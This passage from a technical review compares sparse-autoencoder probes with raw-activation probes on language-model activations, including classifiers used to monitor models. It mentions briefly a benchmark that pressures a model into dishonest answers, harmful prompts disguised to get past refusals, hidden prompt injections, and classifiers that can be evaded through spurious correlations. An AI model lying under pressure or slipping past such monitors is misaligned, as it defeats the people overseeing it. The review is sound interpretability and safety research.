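ProbeSAE is closer to the question of whether latents make better classifiers. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, started from existing SAEs and trained them further on 100,000 labelled examples per task:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents + β × cross-entropy on the labels

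They chose β on validation data and fitted a new probe to the finished latents. Their summary gives these AUCs:

| Task, model and layer | Original SAE | ProbeSAE | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B, 13 | 0.813 | 0.867 | 0.806 |
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 0.803 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B, 17 | 0.830 | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| Sentiment, Gemma 2 2B, 24 | 0.790 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
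| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B, 17 | 0.712 | 0.879 | 0.888 |

The largest gain is in the last row, where label training closes about 95% of the gap between the original SAE and the raw activation. On toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, ProbeSAE scores 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the raw-activation probe.

ProbeSAE uses the labels to train its encoder as well as the logistic regression that follows it, so these gains don't show that ordinary SAEs, which learn their latents without labels, find good latents for classification. The encoder has about 38 million weights for Gemma 2 2B, and together with the logistic regression it forms a neural network with one hidden layer. To see whether the SAE structure helps, a researcher would have to compare ProbeSAE with a small neural network trained on the raw activations with the same 100,000 labels. A linear probe is too weak a baseline because it can't use non-linear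 patterns.

Some of the improvement could also come from further training on text like the test data, with or without labels. Malandri and colleagues trained versions with β = 0 to separate the two effects, but they left these versions out of their summary of scores.

Label training also removes much of an SAE's advantage when labels are scarce. A researcher with 300 labelled film reviews can use an ordinary SAE as it is, but has far too few labels to retrain its encoder on them. A latent that tracks toxicity after label training is also weaker evidence that the language model had a separate direction for toxicity, because the training rewarded the SAE for producing such a latent.

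## Which classifier is more accurate on data like its training data?

Raw-activation probes are usually at least as accurate as SAE probes when the test data resemble the training data. The main evidence is a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They tested both kinds of probe with plentiful labels, scarce labels, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for SAE probes on average. SAE probes did outperform raw-activation probes on some individual tasks, and they did better when they could use latents from the whole text.

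### The tasks and the methods

The 113 tasks are deliberately varied. They include deciding whether a news headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, whether a named place in New York is in Manhattan and whether a tweet expresses happiness. Texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

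- Logistic regression with an L2 penalty.
- PCA regression, which keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most (100 at most) and fits an unpenalised logistic regression to them.
- Nearest neighbours, which labels an example by the most similar training examples.
- XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.
- A small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

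Each method had ten possible settings. Plain logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC, so the more flexible methods rarely captured information that a linear probe had missed.

The six SAE probes were all logistic regressions with an L1 penalty. Each used the top 16 or 128 latents from an SAE with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

### The "quiver of arrows" test

If researchers try many methods and report the one with the best test score, the side with more entries has an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a test they call the quiver of arrows, in which each method is an arrow. For each task, the steps are:

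1. Pick the raw-activation method with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
2. Add the SAE probes, pick again by validation AUC and record the test AUC of the new choice.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The result is the gain that someone would get from adding SAE probes to their existing methods. It can be negative, as in this invented example:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
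|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| PCA regression on raw activations | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| SAE probe, 128 latents | 0.934 | 0.919 |

The SAE probe has the highest validation AUC, so it is chosen when it is added to the candidate methods, and the test AUC falls from 0.925 to 0.919. Mistakes like this are easy to make with so few validation examples. When a fifth of 1,024 labelled examples are used for validation, an AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016. Some of that noise cancels because all the methods score the same examples, but the rest can still change which method is chosen when their AUCs are close.

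The test also makes any gain look smaller by averaging it over tasks where SAE probes make no difference. When no SAE probe scores highest on a task's validation data, adding SAE probes doesn't change which method is chosen, so the difference is exactly zero. If SAE probes added 0.02 on 14 tasks and changed nothing on the other 99, the average would rise by only 0.0025.

### Plentiful labels

Under standard conditions, each task had balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. An SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks. Six of the eleven methods were SAE probes, so they would have come first on about 62 tasks if all eleven had been equally good. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

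Kantamneni and colleagues also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The SAE probes had a lower mean AUC in every condition, so dilution doesn't explain the negative result. The lower AUC did not surprise the researchers when labels were plentiful, since the SAE's prior structure can add little when the dataset is large and balanced.

The main tests were repeated on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with about 128,000 latents. Again, SAE probes were no better overall, although they did much better on a few tasks. This SAE had an L0 of only 55, compared with 408 for one of the Gemma SAEs. On Gemma, a higher L0 gave better probes, so the Llama test may somewhat understate how well SAE probes can perform.

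### Scarce, unbalanced and wrong labels

To test whether latents help more under difficult conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues varied three things:

| Condition | Range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce labels | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver of arrows |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95% | Quiver of arrows |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped labels from 0% to 50% | Logistic regression on raw activations against one SAE probe |

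None of the three gave SAE probes a meaningful average advantage at any point in its range.

**Scarce labels.** When there were very few labels, the researchers often selected SAE probes based on validation data, but this is weak evidence in the probes' favour. With only a few examples, many methods get a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The tie-break made the test closer to a direct comparison when there were few labels, and SAE probes still brought no average gain.

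One likely reason is that a raw-activation probe with a strong L2 penalty needs fewer labels than its 3,584 weights suggest. At the minimum, the derivative of the cross-entropy plus λ × w_j is zero. With balanced classes and a very large λ, this gives

w_j ≈ (mean of input j over positive examples − mean over negative examples) / 4λ

The probe then scores each text along the difference between the class means. Even a few dozen examples can give a usable estimate of that difference. An SAE probe has to use the same few examples to pick its latents.

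**Unbalanced classes.** The test sets had the same class balance as the training sets. AUC doesn't depend on that balance, so the difficulty comes from having few examples of the rarer class. SAE probes were selected using validation data more often when the imbalance was most extreme, again without an average gain.

**Wrong labels.** Here the researchers flipped some training labels at random and tested on correct ones. They didn't use the quiver because the validation labels were wrong too. Random flips don't favour either method, but they make the choice noisier. If a share f of the labels is wrong in both classes and the classes are balanced, a probe with a true AUC of A has an expected validation AUC of

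0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (A − 0.5)

With 30% of labels flipped, a true difference of 0.02 between two probes shrinks to 0.008, which a small validation set can easily miss.

The SAE probe in this comparison used 128 latents from the narrowest SAE. It beat logistic regression on many datasets, but did worse on average and performed poorly as the noise increased. Restricting a probe to a few latents makes it less able to fit wrong labels, but a stronger L2 penalty also limits what a raw-activation probe can fit.

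### Using every token

The results so far use only the last token. As Kantamneni and colleagues recount, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw-activation probes on a dataset about bioweapons. The Anthropic team took the maximum over all tokens of each latent for the SAE probes and of each raw coordinate for the baseline.

Max pooling is a poor way to combine raw coordinates across tokens. Suppose the sum of two coordinates measures praise, and a review has two tokens with the values (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Both sums are 0, so neither token contains praise. But the coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3), which has a sum of 6, because pooling has combined values from different tokens into a vector that never occurred in the review. Latents largely avoid this problem because a latent's maximum shows whether it was active anywhere in the text.

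Attention pooling is a fairer baseline because it scores each token before combining them. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often SAE probes won under three comparisons:

| SAE probes | Raw-activation baselines | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max pooling, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

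The paper reports 60 datasets, but its detailed table lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% therefore comes from about five datasets. Five datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that much of the apparent advantage came from letting only the SAE probes use the whole text.

The AUCs on individual tasks show where pooling matters. The SAE column below takes the best of six test scores, from two SAEs and three ways of combining tokens, which makes it slightly too favourable to SAEs:

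| Task | Raw, last token | Best SAE probe | Raw, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| Whether two sentences are logically unrelated | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

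In the first four tasks, a word that indicates the answer can appear anywhere, and both kinds of pooled probe are more accurate than the last-token probe. In the last two tasks, the answer depends on how two sentences relate. The language model has to combine the sentences first, and the last token is a good place to find the result.

A last-token baseline may also partly explain Gallifant and colleagues' more favourable results. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating this as the full explanation. The two conflicting studies both tested pooling, and they would need to use the same model, data, feature selection and classifier to settle the disagreement.

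### Newer SAE designs

If poor SAEs were the problem, better ones should make better classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, from the original ReLU version of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, which learns latents in nested groups. All had about 16,000 latents and used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each design, they averaged the test AUC over the tasks at each available L0 and took the highest average.

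The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between datasets. With only eight designs, the test could have missed a modest trend. Still, 14 months of work on SAE design, much of it aimed at better reconstruction, had not produced a clear gain in classification.

### A handful of positive examples

Someone who monitors a language model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this case with 13 probes: linear, SAE and cosine-similarity probes with four kinds of pooling each, and one attention probe. A cosine-similarity probe has no weights to train and measures whether an activation points more towards the average positive example or the average negative one.

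The two tasks were to detect spam emails from activations in Gemma 2 9B and to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. The researchers kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that the probes would detect the concept and not the model's ignorance. This removed emails that Gemma misjudged, which probably made the spam task easier.

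They compared training on all the available negatives with training on equal numbers of each class. The table shows the average gains from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives caught when the probe flags 1% of negatives by mistake:

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1,750 negatives | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
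| Spam, 1,750 negatives | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Honesty, 340 negatives | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty, 340 negatives | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

Extra negatives improve AUC most when positives are very scarce, plausibly because the probe learns from them how harmless examples normally vary and so relies less on chance features of the few positives.

For spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra positive examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real positives. Making 10 or 20 times as many hurt performance overall, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. SAE probes, however, kept improving at these higher ratios.

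That exception doesn't show that SAE probes were more accurate than the others. Tyagi and Heimersheim plot each probe's scores but draw no conclusion about whether SAE probes beat linear ones. The averages in the table don't show this either, because they cover the five best probes of any type. Each SAE probe used a generous 1,024 latents, and a wider SAE with a lower L0 did worse. A first version, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, appeared at a workshop in 2025.

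### Other head-to-head results

Two studies from 2026 support the negative result, and one of them suggests how sparse features could do better. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compared SAE latents with the output of an older technique called sparse coding. An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one step. Sparse coding instead searches separately for the best sparse description h of each activation x:

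minimise over h: ½‖x − Wh‖² + λ Σ |h_j|

The columns of W are the learned directions, as in an SAE's decoder. The researchers solved this problem with an algorithm called FISTA, which repeats gradient steps and soft thresholding. They learned W by alternating between improving h and improving W. Then they trained a logistic probe on each type of input for eight text-classification datasets and measured accuracy:

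| Input to the probe | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Pythia-70M, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 95.62% | 92.21% |
| SAE latents | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Sparse coding | 95.79% | 92.38% |

The caption of the paper's second results table names Gemma, but its numbers match what the text says about Pythia.

On Gemma, the SAE probe was less accurate than the raw-activation probe on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, a news dataset, it was more accurate by 0.07 points, less than the standard error. Sparse coding was more accurate than the SAE on all eight datasets and than the raw activation on six, but its average lead over the raw activation was only 0.17 points.

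Barin-Pacela and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better results from sparse features. A language model may represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose there are a million concepts and 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical model has about 4,000, which is enough only for the non-linear method.

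Current SAEs don't seem to realise this potential. In tests on synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly helped, so they blame the shortfall more on the directions than on the encoder.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on synthetic activations built from known sparse features, which should suit an SAE. Logistic regressions on the activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with a mean F1 of 0.974 and a mean AUC of 0.9999. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88. But the logistic regressions were trained on 1.6 million labelled activations, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with only a few hundred labels.

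### The penalty changed together with the inputs

Kantamneni and colleagues used an L2 penalty for logistic regressions on raw activations and an L1 penalty for SAE probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim did the same. A difference in AUC between the two kinds of classifier could therefore come from the latents, the penalty or both.

Two invented scenarios show why this matters. The studies measured only the first and last rows:

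| Probe | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, L2 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Raw activation, L1 | 0.940 | 0.920 |
| SAE latents, L2 | 0.930 | 0.950 |
| SAE latents, L1 | 0.930 | 0.930 |

In both scenarios, the SAE probe's AUC appears to be 0.01 lower than the linear probe's. In scenario 1, the latents cause this difference. In scenario 2, the latents raise the AUC by 0.01, but the L1 penalty lowers it by 0.02.

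Scenario 2 seems less likely, because L1 should suit latents if only a few of them matter for the task. The confound matters less for choosing a classifier in practice than for explaining the result, because each type of input had the penalty that should suit it in theory. It matters most for the explanation when there are few labels, because the penalty then has the most influence.

A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects by training all four probes in the table on the same examples. For each dataset, the researcher would compute three quantities from the test AUCs:

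effect of latents = ½ [(latents L2 − raw L2) + (latents L1 − raw L1)]

effect of L1 = ½ [(raw L1 − raw L2) + (latents L1 − latents L2)]

interaction = (latents L1 − latents L2) − (raw L1 − raw L2)

A positive interaction would mean that L1 helps latents more than it helps raw coordinates, as the theory predicts.

All four probes should use the same layer, tokens and data splits, but each needs its own range of penalties because latents and raw coordinates have different scales. Kantamneni and colleagues also shortlisted latents but not raw coordinates, which is a third difference, so the experiment should shortlist both or neither, and ideally try each option. Repeating it with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 labels, using many random training sets at each size, would show whether the answer depends on the amount of data. A probe on randomly chosen latents, which Delisle and Tan include among their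 baselines, would show how much selecting the latents contributes to accuracy.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* already reuses the 113 tasks with an L1 penalty on every probe, so only the inputs change. However, it compares MLP neurons with learned features rather than residual-stream coordinates with latents. *sae probes*, a software package for running these benchmarks, includes the type of penalty in the file names of its SAE results, so testing both penalties on latents should take little new code.

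### The case for SAE probes

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that classification is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. Even a perfect list of the model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage over raw activations, so a negative result doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. They also accept that a better-tuned SAE probe might be more accurate than the baselines, but argue that researchers should put the same effort into both. Their own early results in favour of SAEs disappeared when they worked harder on the baselines.

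There are two reasons to think their SAE probes could have been better. On almost every dataset, the AUC kept rising as they increased the number of latents up to 512, but the main comparison stopped at 128. The 16-latent probes also used a ranking that favours latents with large values. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, Kantamneni and colleagues found that correcting for this improves probes with fewer than 32 latents. Using more latents and correcting the ranking might not close the gap, but both changes are easy to test.

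A person can also read descriptions of the latents an SAE probe uses, which is an advantage that AUC doesn't measure. Reading them helped Kantamneni and colleagues find wrong labels in a grammar dataset, although an ordinary probe led them to the same problem. Someone who needs to check what a classifier relies on might accept a slightly lower AUC to get these descriptions, provided they are accurate.

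## Which classifier holds up better on new kinds of data?

Raw-activation probes have usually been more accurate than SAE probes on new kinds of data, but there are exceptions, including one test on translated and encoded text. Either kind of probe can score almost perfectly on held-out examples from the source it was trained on and then fail badly on data from other sources.

### The arguments on each side

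The case for SAE probes depends on which patterns a probe picks up during training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a report from Google DeepMind, distinguish three kinds:

- Noise appears only in the training examples.
- A spurious correlation also holds in other examples from the same source, but not elsewhere.
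- The true signal holds everywhere.

With enough examples, both types of probe ignore the noise. Their performance on new data then depends on how much they rely on spurious correlations.

The positive film reviews in a training set might contain praise, but also tend to be short and mention festivals. A raw-activation probe can use all of these cues through small changes to its 3,584 weights, while a probe limited to a few latents has to leave most of them out. If one latent tracks praise, the limited probe may use little else, and praise still indicates a positive review in restaurant reviews. Smith and colleagues therefore expected sparse SAE probes to do better on new data.

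This argument can fail in several ways. The SAE may have a latent for festivals as clear as the one for praise, and the training labels can't show which to prefer. The praise latent may be narrower than the label, for example if it responds only to praise in English. The SAE may discard part of the signal, or the label may not correspond to any short list of latents.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind report describes a latent that tracks a concept slightly different from the labelled one, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two concepts. If each concept is present in half the examples, they agree on 99% of them. A probe trained on those examples would gain little accuracy by using anything besides that latent, but the two concepts could disagree on 20% of examples in a new kind of text.

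### Other languages and encodings

The best-known evidence for SAE probes comes from Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal note on preliminary work at Anthropic. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using synthetic prompts related to bioweapons. They translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some of it in base64, which represents text as strings of letters and digits.

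On this test set, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. In another example, the raw-activation probe gave a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia a different label when it was written in text-message shorthand, while the SAE probe labelled both versions correctly.

The advantage did not extend to prompts written by people. On those, raw activations slightly outperformed latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Two choices that helped on synthetic prompts also failed to help there:

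| Choice | Synthetic prompts | Human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over all tokens instead of the last token | Better | Worse |
| Extra biology text in the SAE's training data | Better | No improvement |

Bricken and colleagues suggest that max pooling may have overfitted the synthetic data, because it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They also found that latents worked well only if the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts used the same conversation format as the language model's own training.

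Translating a synthetic prompt changes its form but keeps its content, so the translation can also keep quirks of the original. One latent responded to a formatting style unrelated to harm and was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones. Removing it and retraining the classifier lowered performance on the translated set but made no difference on human-written prompts, so part of the score on the translated set came from a spurious correlation. Such correlations are also a security problem, because someone who knows about one may be able to evade the classifier. Bricken and colleagues found that both kinds of classifier were vulnerable.

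Kantamneni and colleagues tested more kinds of change and got the opposite overall result. They trained probes on eight of their tasks under standard conditions and tested them on 300 shifted examples:

| Tasks | What changed |
|---|---|
| Grammar; logical entailment | Harder examples from an existing benchmark |
| Three tasks on detecting a phrase, such as "living room" | The language |
| Whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician | Altered names, or cartoon characters instead |

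Logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than the SAE probe. The comparison used one SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, chosen because descriptions of its latents were available. SAEs with a higher L0 had produced better probes on the original data, so this choice may have lowered the SAE probe's accuracy.

The "living room" task shows how a latent can be too narrow. One latent detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were in French. If a latent is active on a share t of the positive examples and on none of the negative ones, its AUC is

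0.5 + t/2

An AUC of 0.99 would then mean that the latent was active on 98% of the positive examples, and 0.64 would mean 28%. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The remaining signal in French probably came from other words in the sentences.

The researchers also tested whether spurious latents explained the failures. For three tasks on which the SAE probe did badly, they took the eight latents with the largest class differences and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance, given their descriptions and the planned shift in the data. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on entailment. The paper reports a change of 0.077 on the politician task but is inconsistent about whether the AUC rose or fell. These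 gains are uncertain, because an AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03 with 300 balanced examples. They are also much smaller than the drop in AUC from English to French.

Latents vary in how much they depend on language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found latents that are active mostly for a single language, and used them to identify a text's language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found some toxicity latents that several languages share, and some that transfer well from English. A broad concept such as danger may be more likely to have a shared latent than a two-word English phrase, which would help explain why Anthropic's results differ from the "living room" failure.

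### New kinds of harmful prompt

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would have refused. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets. Both sets included harmful requests with added text meant to get past the model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a harmful text. The test set used different versions of both kinds of request.

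The raw-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the original data and 0.999 on the new data. Single latents could not fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents were near-perfect on held-out data from the original source but clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Choosing the latents by class difference or with an L1 penalty gave similar results.

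The SAE might have lacked suitable latents because its training text did not include the model's own conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the raw-activation probe. Several other ways of training on chat data did about as well.

An SAE probe could barely improve on a score of 0.999. The SAE also contributed to the raw-activation probe's success. By inspecting the SAE's latents, the researchers noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. Otherwise, the raw-activation probe might have learned to detect question marks.

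### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE probe can do worse because the SAE has discarded information or because the probe uses too few latents. To separate these explanations, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction x̂. If e is the reconstruction error, then

x = x̂ + e, so w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

A raw-activation probe can use both terms, while a probe on x̂ can use only w·x̂. Both have 3,584 inputs, and the probe on x̂ can draw on every active latent. A gap between them therefore can't come from a short list of latents. The table shows how much lower the AUC was with x̂:

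| SAE | Training data | Held-out data, same source | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction lost almost none of the information the probe needed on the original data. On the new data, that loss was 27 times larger with the original SAE and 16 times larger with the fine-tuned one.

This could mean that x̂ lacks the information needed to classify the new prompts, or that x̂ contains it but the probe relies on a direction that worked only for the original prompts. Training a second probe on reconstructions of some of the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If it scored near 1.0 on the rest, x̂ would still contain the information.

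Fine-tuning closed only about a fifth of this gap on new data, compared with about half the gap for SAE probes. Fine-tuning may have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer latents. Smith and colleagues warn that their set-up may be noisy, so this difference is only suggestive.

Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on the other part, e, did about as well as one trained on latents or raw activations. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the prediction from e to the latents closed the gap.

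A linear probe on e can classify well even when the SAE has found the right direction, because the L1 penalty in SAE training shrinks the latents' values. If a latent should be 10 but the SAE outputs 9, a tenth of its contribution stays in e. The probe can make up for this smaller signal with a larger weight. Bricken and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it.

In a discussion of the Google DeepMind report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that sparse-probe experiments are weak evidence about the quality of an SAE. He thinks a probe on a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe even if the SAE were perfect. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of concepts. He thinks it would be fairer to have a person choose which latents to keep, based on their understanding of them. The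 pruning experiment on the "living room" task automated this choice and produced small gains. Part of his objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, because that test doesn't limit the number of latents.

### Leaving out whole datasets

The near-perfect result on harmful intent is unusual. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on their original data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on new data.

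Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured such losses with 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, two of which he merged. He trained probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw-activation probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the left-out datasets, where the SAE probe scored 0.838. Both probes used an L2 penalty.

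The averages hide an almost even split. On the left-out datasets, the SAE probe was more accurate on 9 and the raw-activation probe on 8, but the raw-activation probe's wins were larger:

| Left-out data | Raw activation | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, mostly malicious instructions hidden in other text | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| Mosscap, all malicious | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| Jayavibhav, half malicious | 69.1% | 76.6% |
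| Enron emails, all harmless | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 76.4% |

Without BIPIA, the average lead shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.1.

On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe had a weighted accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 68.3% for the raw-activation probe. These scores depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5. Fomin reports an AUC of 0.920 for raw activations on this model, so the raw-activation probe may have ranked the prompts well but had the wrong threshold.

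Latents did not protect the SAE probe from spurious correlations. To find latents that depended on one dataset, Fomin compared each latent's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight when he left out dataset i:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / w_j, over all i

A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much for that weight. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 44% on Gemma. Setting these latents to zero on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents carried similar information.

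A classifier also identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using SAE latents, compared with 86.4% using raw activations from the same layer. An SAE can therefore make accidental patterns easier to detect, as well as useful ones.

### A concept that takes different forms

A classifier for an abstract concept may have to recognise it in very different texts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that detect whether a question is answerable, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They trained on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. At layer 31, the best single latents were about 80% accurate on this kind of data, and the raw-activation probe was about 90% accurate.

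They then tested both on four other datasets:

- **IDK** has short passages and questions much like SQuAD's. A few latents matched the raw-activation probe.
- **BoolQ** has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The latents did badly.
- **Equation** asks for a result that may depend on an unknown variable. Several latents did well, and so did the raw-activation probe.
- **Celebrity** asks the age of someone who is either famous or has an invented name. A few latents did fairly well, while the raw-activation probe did badly.

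When the researchers selected latents separately for each dataset, they found one with over 80% accuracy for each. Suitable latents therefore existed, but selecting them using SQuAD labels often missed them, so someone with only those labels would not know which latent to trust on the Celebrity questions. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

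The raw-activation probes were unreliable in a different way. When Heindrich and colleagues retrained them on ten random samples of SQuAD, the probes' accuracy on the new datasets varied strongly, even though their weights pointed in similar directions. A small difference in direction can barely affect accuracy on one kind of text but change it a lot on another. Rewording the SQuAD prompts had little effect on either type of classifier.

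Classifiers can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In synthetic tests, Barin-Pacela and colleagues left certain combinations out of the training data and tested on those. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding reached an accuracy of about 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the activations. Sparse coding with the true concept directions reached about 0.97, so concept-level inputs carried over well when the directions were good. SAE latents had no consistent advantage in these tests, and sparse coding lost its advantage as the number of concepts grew and the directions became harder to learn. No public benchmark covers withheld combinations in ordinary text, so it is unclear how often they cause failures in practice.

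### Why the findings differ

The studies used different kinds of new data. Bricken and colleagues kept the questions and changed the language or encoding, which suits latents that respond to meaning in any language. Heindrich and colleagues changed what makes a question unanswerable, so a latent that worked for facts missing from a passage could be useless for questions about celebrities. Smith and colleagues changed the datasets and disguises, but their training set already contained several disguises and harmless lookalikes. That variety, along with the cleaning, may explain why their raw-activation probe did much better on new data than the ones in *False Sense of Security*.

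The two studies also used different SAE probes. Anthropic's could draw on many latents from an SAE with extra biology training, while Heindrich and colleagues relied mostly on single latents from a general-purpose SAE. A probe that uses one latent fails completely if that latent is too narrow, but a probe that uses many may include others that still work.

Pooling matters too, but its effect depends on the task. In Bricken and colleagues' tests on synthetic prompts, latents beat raw activations only with max pooling. Smith and colleagues gained little from max pooling, probably because the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message. Neither team tested attention pooling, which might have strengthened the raw-activation probe and reduced Anthropic's gap of 0.06.

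The type of classifier can also favour either latents or raw activations. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), latents did better than raw activations at detecting machine-written text, on the original data and on other subsets. The classifier was XGBoost, whose decision trees compare one input with a threshold at each step. That suits latents, but works poorly on raw coordinates if the signal is spread over many of them. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents beat raw activations in decision trees, although the trees did worse than logistic regression. An advantage in trees therefore doesn't show that latents would beat a linear probe.

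Someone choosing between the two classifiers should test both on more than one source that resembles the expected new data, and leave those sources out of training entirely. Several sources are needed because the better probe changed from dataset to dataset in Fomin's experiment.

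## Do the two classifiers make the same decisions for the same reasons?

Raw-activation probes and SAE probes can have almost the same accuracy and still label many texts differently. Published comparisons report a separate accuracy or AUC for each classifier, but none seems to report how often the two give the same label to the same text.

"Agreement" can mean that two classifiers have similar scores, give each example the same label, or rely on the same information. None of these guarantees the others, so each must be measured separately.

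### What similar scores leave open

Suppose a raw-activation probe labels 90% of film reviews correctly and an SAE probe 88%. With only two possible labels, they disagree on a review exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If m is the share of reviews that both get wrong, then

disagreement = 10% + 12% − 2m

The classifiers disagree on 2% of reviews if the overlap m is at its maximum of 10%, and on 22% if they never make the same mistake (m = 0). If their errors are independent, m is 1.2% and they disagree on 19.6%.

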